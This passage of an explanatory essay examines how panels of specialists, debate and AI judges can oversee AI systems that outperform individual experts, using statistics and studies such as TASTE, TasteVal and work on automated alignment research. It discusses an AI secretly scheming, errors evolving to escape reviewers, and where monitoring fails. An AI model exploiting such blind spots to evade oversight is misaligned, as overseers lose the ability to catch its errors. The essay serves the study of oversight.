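In the earlier example with three medical specialists, a system that was right 88% of the time beat each of them overall, but each was still right 90% of the time in their own field. How much a specialist's objection is worth depends on how far ahead the system is. On yes-or-no questions, the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If they err independently, a specialist who is right 90% of the time wins this share of the disagreements:

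| System's accuracy | Only the specialist is right | Only the system is right | Specialist is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 10.8% of questions | 8.8% | 55% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 8% |

Always siding with the specialist against the 95%-accurate system would make the answers less accurate. But the specialist's objection raises the chance that the system is wrong from 5% to 32%, which justifies a second look.

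These figures assume that the specialist works out an answer from scratch. Checking a proposed answer is often easier, and panel oversight depends on this difference. Suppose a specialist who checks the 95% system catches 90% of its mistakes and wrongly objects to 2% of its correct answers. Then about 70% of the objections are right.

### Asking a specialist what the answer is not

Yin and colleagues designed a way to measure a system's accuracy with specialists who can each judge only one field. Every question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different field, and the procedure has four steps:

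1. Choose one of the K specialists at random, whatever the system answered.
2. Ask whether the right answer is the one in that specialist's field.
3. Record a "yes" as the right answer. Record a "no" as ruling out one option.
4. Among the questions with a "no", find the share on which the system avoided the ruled-out option. Call this share q.

A correct answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so it gets caught with probability 1 / (K − 1). If the system's accuracy is A, then:

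1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which rearranges to A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose each question has four options, the specialists rule out one, and the system avoids that option 92% of the time. It picks the ruled-out option on the other 8% of questions. Ruling out one option exposes only a third of the system's wrong answers, so its true error rate is about 24%, and its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 76%.

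Multiplying by three also multiplies the effect of luck. To be as precise as a given number of full labels, which state the right answer, the analyst needs this many times as many "no" answers:

1 + (K − 2) / A = 1 + 2 / 0.76 = 3.6

For the 76% system, an estimate from 300 full labels is typically off by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for one from 300 "no" answers. It would take about 1,090 "no" answers to estimate as accurately as 300 full labels do.

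The "yes" answers are full labels, so Yin and colleagues also combine the estimates from the "yes" and "no" answers, giving more weight to the more precise one. With four options, 1,200 questions should produce about 300 "yes" answers and 900 "no" answers. Together these give an estimate as precise as one from about 550 full labels.

That doesn't save much of the experts' time. If the analyst instead asked the specialists one at a time about each question, stopping at a "yes" or when only one option remained, each full label would take 2.25 answers on average, so the same 1,200 answers would produce about 530 full labels. The advantage of the random method is that each question needs only one specialist, which matters when specialists are scattered and busy.

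An analyst who wants to check only one system could do better still by asking the specialist whose option the system chose. If the system says heart disease, the cardiologist's "yes" or "no" settles whether it is right. Labels from randomly chosen specialists are more useful for comparing many systems, because they don't depend on any system's answer.

Both approaches assume that the right specialist can recognise the right answer. Together, the panel's members therefore know enough to answer every question, though no single member does. So the method suits a system that is better than each expert individually, but not one that is better than all of them combined.

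### Simulated analysts and doctors

Yin and colleagues tested the method without any specialists. They took questions with known answers and generated the replies that perfectly reliable specialists would have given. In the finance test, a language model sorted Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries, as if each industry had its own analyst. In the medical test, it sorted summaries of medical papers into five groups of diseases. The table shows the estimated accuracy and its typical error in percentage points:

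| Test | From "yes" answers | From "no" answers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, 496 reports | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 18.0% ± 6.5 |
| Finance, 3,269 reports | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |
| Medical summaries | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

Adding the "no" answers made every estimate more precise, but only slightly in finance, because ruling out one industry in 16 gives little information about which is right. In the smaller finance test, the estimate from about 465 "no" answers was less than half as precise as the estimate from about 31 "yes" answers. According to the formula, one full label is worth 71 "no" answers when a system is right 20% of the time and there are 16 options. In the medical test, one full label was worth only about five "no" answers.

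This is a difficulty for a method that relies on narrow expertise, because as experts specialise further, a problem involves more fields and each specialist's "no" is weaker evidence about the answer.

In a third experiment, Yin and colleagues used the estimates to improve an AI system. Two search programs, ADAS and AFlow, tested different ways of organising a language model's work, such as having it draft an answer and then criticise it, and scored each design by the accuracy estimated from "no" answers. The searches changed only the instructions and steps around the model. On science questions, mathematics questions and the medical summaries, the resulting systems beat several designed by hand. Yin and colleagues ran each search with two versions of the score and reported the better result, which may slightly overstate the improvement.

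Real specialists make mistakes, and the effect on the estimate depends heavily on which ones. If they wrongly answer "no" to 5% of the cases in their own field, the estimate for the 76% system falls to about 73%, which is a tolerable error. But if the cases that mislead the system also mislead the specialists, so that they accept half of its wrong answers in their own fields, the measured share of ruled-out options it avoids rises from 92% to about 96%. Because the formula triples the effect of mistakes the specialists miss as well as those they catch, the system's estimated accuracy then rises to 87.5%.

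Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and point to existing variants of the method that could help. They also suggest turning some open-ended problems into multiple-choice ones. For example, when a large computer system fails, the engineers responsible for each part could say whether the fault lies in theirs. But a fault may lie in how two parts fit together, in which case every engineer could truthfully say that their own part works. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software reported thruster data in imperial units and another was written for metric units.

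### Errors between fields

A panel of specialists can approve a wrong answer if each of them checks only the part in their own field. Suppose an AI system plans treatment for a patient with an irregular heartbeat and a fungal infection. It chooses warfarin, a standard drug to prevent blood clots, and fluconazole, a standard drug for the infection. A heart specialist who checks only the warfarin and an infection specialist who checks only the fluconazole may both approve. But fluconazole slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so the patient could bleed dangerously.

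Suppose 30% of a system's errors lie between fields, and the specialists catch 90% of errors inside fields but only 20% of those between them. The panel then catches:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%

These numbers are invented, but a low figure for errors between fields is plausible. In the hidden-profile experiments, most groups failed when the answer depended on facts that different members held. The panel's success depends heavily on where the errors lie:

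| Share of errors between fields | Share of all errors the panel catches |
|---|---|
| 10% | 83% |
| 30% | 69% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 34% |

Fixing the errors a panel finds moves the system down this table, because a larger share of the remaining errors lie between fields. If a system makes 100 errors, 70 inside fields and 30 between them, the panel catches 63 of the first kind and 6 of the second. Once developers fix those, 7 errors remain inside fields and 24 between them, so 77% are now between fields. At the same rates, a second review would catch only 36% of the remaining errors, and the share caught in later reviews would fall toward 20%. These estimates are optimistic, since a panel that missed an error once will probably miss it again.

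Meanwhile, the panel's reports would make the improvement look larger than it was. The panel found 69 errors in the first review and would find about 11 in the second, a drop of 84%, while the true number of errors fell by 69%.

One remedy is to add more specialists of the same kind. If two independent specialists in each field review everything, and each catches errors at the original rates, the panel catches 99% of errors inside fields and 36% of those between them, or 80% overall. Keeping one specialist per field but raising the catch rate between fields from 20% to 60% would do slightly better, at 81%. A panel might achieve this by assigning someone to ask how the parts fit together, or by having every member state what they have assumed about the others' fields. Stating assumptions worked well for AI agents that each held part of the information, but nobody has measured how much it would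 help human specialists who review an AI system's work.

### Overseers who know less than the model

Early experiments on overseeing AI used non-experts as overseers, in a design called sandwiching that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from experts, who judge the results at the end.

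Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, with known answers in place of the experts. Participants answered exam questions from many subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than without it. They could ask the model the same thing in several ways, notice when its answers conflicted, and judge which parts to believe.

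The experiment was small, with 100 questions and five participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each task who, without help, did far better than the others. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% and the others 57%. Excluding these two people was reasonable because both had also beaten the model, so they didn't fall between it and ordinary people. The model was much weaker than today's. But the result shows that a person can improve on a system that knows more than they do, provided they can spot some of its mistakes.

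Debate is a more structured way to help such a person. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides between them. A judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognise it once an opponent has pointed it out. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the AI debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

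Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate more widely the same year, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. This is fairly encouraging for panels, because a heart specialist judging how a heart drug affects the kidneys mostly lacks information, but less so for problems that are difficult even for someone with all the facts.

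### AI judges that share the system's mistakes

Human specialists are slow and expensive, so developers often use one language model to grade another. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues studied what happens when the two models think alike. They compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they erred independently:

similarity = (actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

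Two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions should agree on 82% of them if their errors are independent (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The first model is then also wrong on 55% of the questions the second gets wrong, so as a judge it would catch at most 45% of the second model's errors, compared with 90% if they erred independently. Both models are still 90% accurate, so testing the judge's own accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

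Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and Kim, Garg and colleagues later found the same in a larger comparison.

AI judges can also be unreliable in simpler ways. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (October 2026), small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts.

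Human specialists may therefore be worth including even when an AI judge is more accurate than they are. On BrainBench, the neuroscience test described earlier, the questions that were hard for the models were mostly different from those that were hard for the experts. Such experts could catch mistakes that a second model would repeat.

### Can a panel judge research proposals?

Specialists often disagree about which research is worth doing, although the methods so far assume that they agree about their own field. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used something close to a panel to build a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

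Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

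| Researcher's confidence | Match before discussion | Match after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as coin tosses would, both before and after discussion. Only the judgments they felt sure of after discussion were clearly better than chance, and these made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. Confidence was a useful signal here, unlike in the experiment with British GPs and actors. An overseer could act on such a panel's confident verdicts and treat the rest as unknown, but would then get no useful verdict on most proposals.

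For the test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers shared that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

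Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though only 18 pairs were suitable for this comparison.

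The test may underrate both the researchers and the models. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that the best model wrote little and couldn't search the web. The researchers could also talk to each other, while each model judged alone.

A larger problem is that the answer key consists of opinions, because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeeded. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoided this by measuring results. In eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert chose experiments and interpreted them while a separate AI wrote the code. The model was scored on how much computing it needed to match the best expert attempt at each task.

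The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the experts. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so the lead could be small. But the standard was high because at least two experts tried each task and only the best attempt counted, which is similar to picking the best answer in hindsight.

The two tests measure different skills, choosing a project and designing experiments for one. Still, the contrast suggests that a model's poor score on *TASTE* doesn't prove poor judgment. The best AI already outperforms small groups of experts on questions that results can settle. On other questions, the experts agree so little that it is hard to tell whether an AI is better or worse than they are.

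### Delphi, decomposition and debate

AI companies hope to automate much of the research on whether their next models are safe. People would then have to judge large amounts of research that they didn't do and may not fully understand. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could lead to a dangerously wrong conclusion even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

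They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgment is systematically wrong. An AI trained on human approval learns to avoid mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. The same process moved the errors in the earlier example into the gaps between fields, but here it happens during training, before any panel sees the work. An AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no human colleague would make them. For example, it might write a test of whether a model will misbehave but include a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

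Bowkis and colleagues consider three ways to help the reviewers. The first is to improve human judgment directly, by choosing and training judges carefully or using a structured method such as Delphi. They expect this to fall short because human judgment has limits that no procedure removes. Delphi's anonymous rounds, for example, can't correct a bias that all the panelists share.

Decomposition breaks a hard question into easier ones and gives each to someone able to answer it. A panel judging whether a new drug is safe might separately consider its effects on the heart, its effects on the liver and the trial's statistics. This helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge, but experts may still disagree on some of them. Small mistakes also add up. If a conclusion depends on ten independent judgments, each right 95% of the time, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time.

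Debate could reduce the judge's work, because the opponent points to the weakest step in an argument and the judge examines only that step. It works best when the conclusion follows logically from the steps, so that a single false step invalidates the argument. Evidence about safety rarely has this form. It usually consists of many uncertain findings, and someone must decide how strongly they support a conclusion when taken together.

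Bowkis and colleagues think that existing methods of decomposition and debate have no good answer to this problem, because the findings' errors are correlated. They give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new AI isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of its own. Suppose scheming is as likely as not beforehand, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the AI is safe as it is if the AI is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds that the AI is safe are:

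3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming AI would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The odds that the AI is safe are then only about 10 to 1, leaving a 9% chance that it is scheming. Each paper could be carefully and honestly written, and ten specialists could each be correct to approve one of them, but the overall conclusion could still be thousands of times too confident.

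This argument is about what could go wrong, and there are few measurements of how often it does. It is strongest for the problem Bowkis and colleagues chose, because with a very capable AI, the first sign of a mistake could be the disaster the review was supposed to prevent. In most sciences, later experiments expose a false assumption, and a hospital that follows a panel's bad advice will usually see some patients fail to recover.

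### How long a panel can keep up

Panels also have to compete with the speed and low cost of the systems they check. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialities would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with ordinary research tools, got 98% of the answers right at an average cost of under $3 each.

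If checking such an answer meant solving the problem again, it could take a leading expert up to a day, even though the answer cost less than a coffee and a sandwich to produce. Someone would also have to find the right expert, because a physicist from a neighbouring speciality would be much slower. Panels can work at this scale only if checking is far quicker than solving, or if they check a small sample.

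The AI systems' lead over the panel is also growing. On Sherburn's measure, the best models' efficiency at experimental research has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores on the same tasks have doubled only about every 15 months, so the lead may be growing more slowly than the first figure suggests. Either rate is fast compared with the years it takes to train a specialist.

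Panels are therefore more likely to provide a temporary check on AI systems in general than a lasting one. They are most useful while each specialist is still about as good as the system in their own field and most of the system's errors fall within a single field. As the system improves, the specialists' objections are right less often and the remaining errors become harder for them to see. A panel can stay useful for longer where answers are easy to check however clever they are, as when a chemist can make a proposed compound and measure its properties. Even then, the check relies mostly on the measurement rather than the chemist's judgment, much as it relies on a proof checker in mathematics.

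Random sampling can make better use of the extra time that panels give overseers. If a panel examines 300 randomly chosen answers and finds nothing wrong, errors it can notice probably occur in fewer than 1% of the system's answers. If the panel catches 69% of errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1.4%. If its catch rate has fallen to 36%, that limit rises to 2.8%. The panel reports the same result in both cases, so an overseer who doesn't know the catch rate can't tell which limit applies.

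One way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the panel finds. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version of this for safety research, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of AI could show when a panel was starting to miss more errors. But it would measure only the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant, and specialists are least likely to think of planting the errors between fields that they already overlook.
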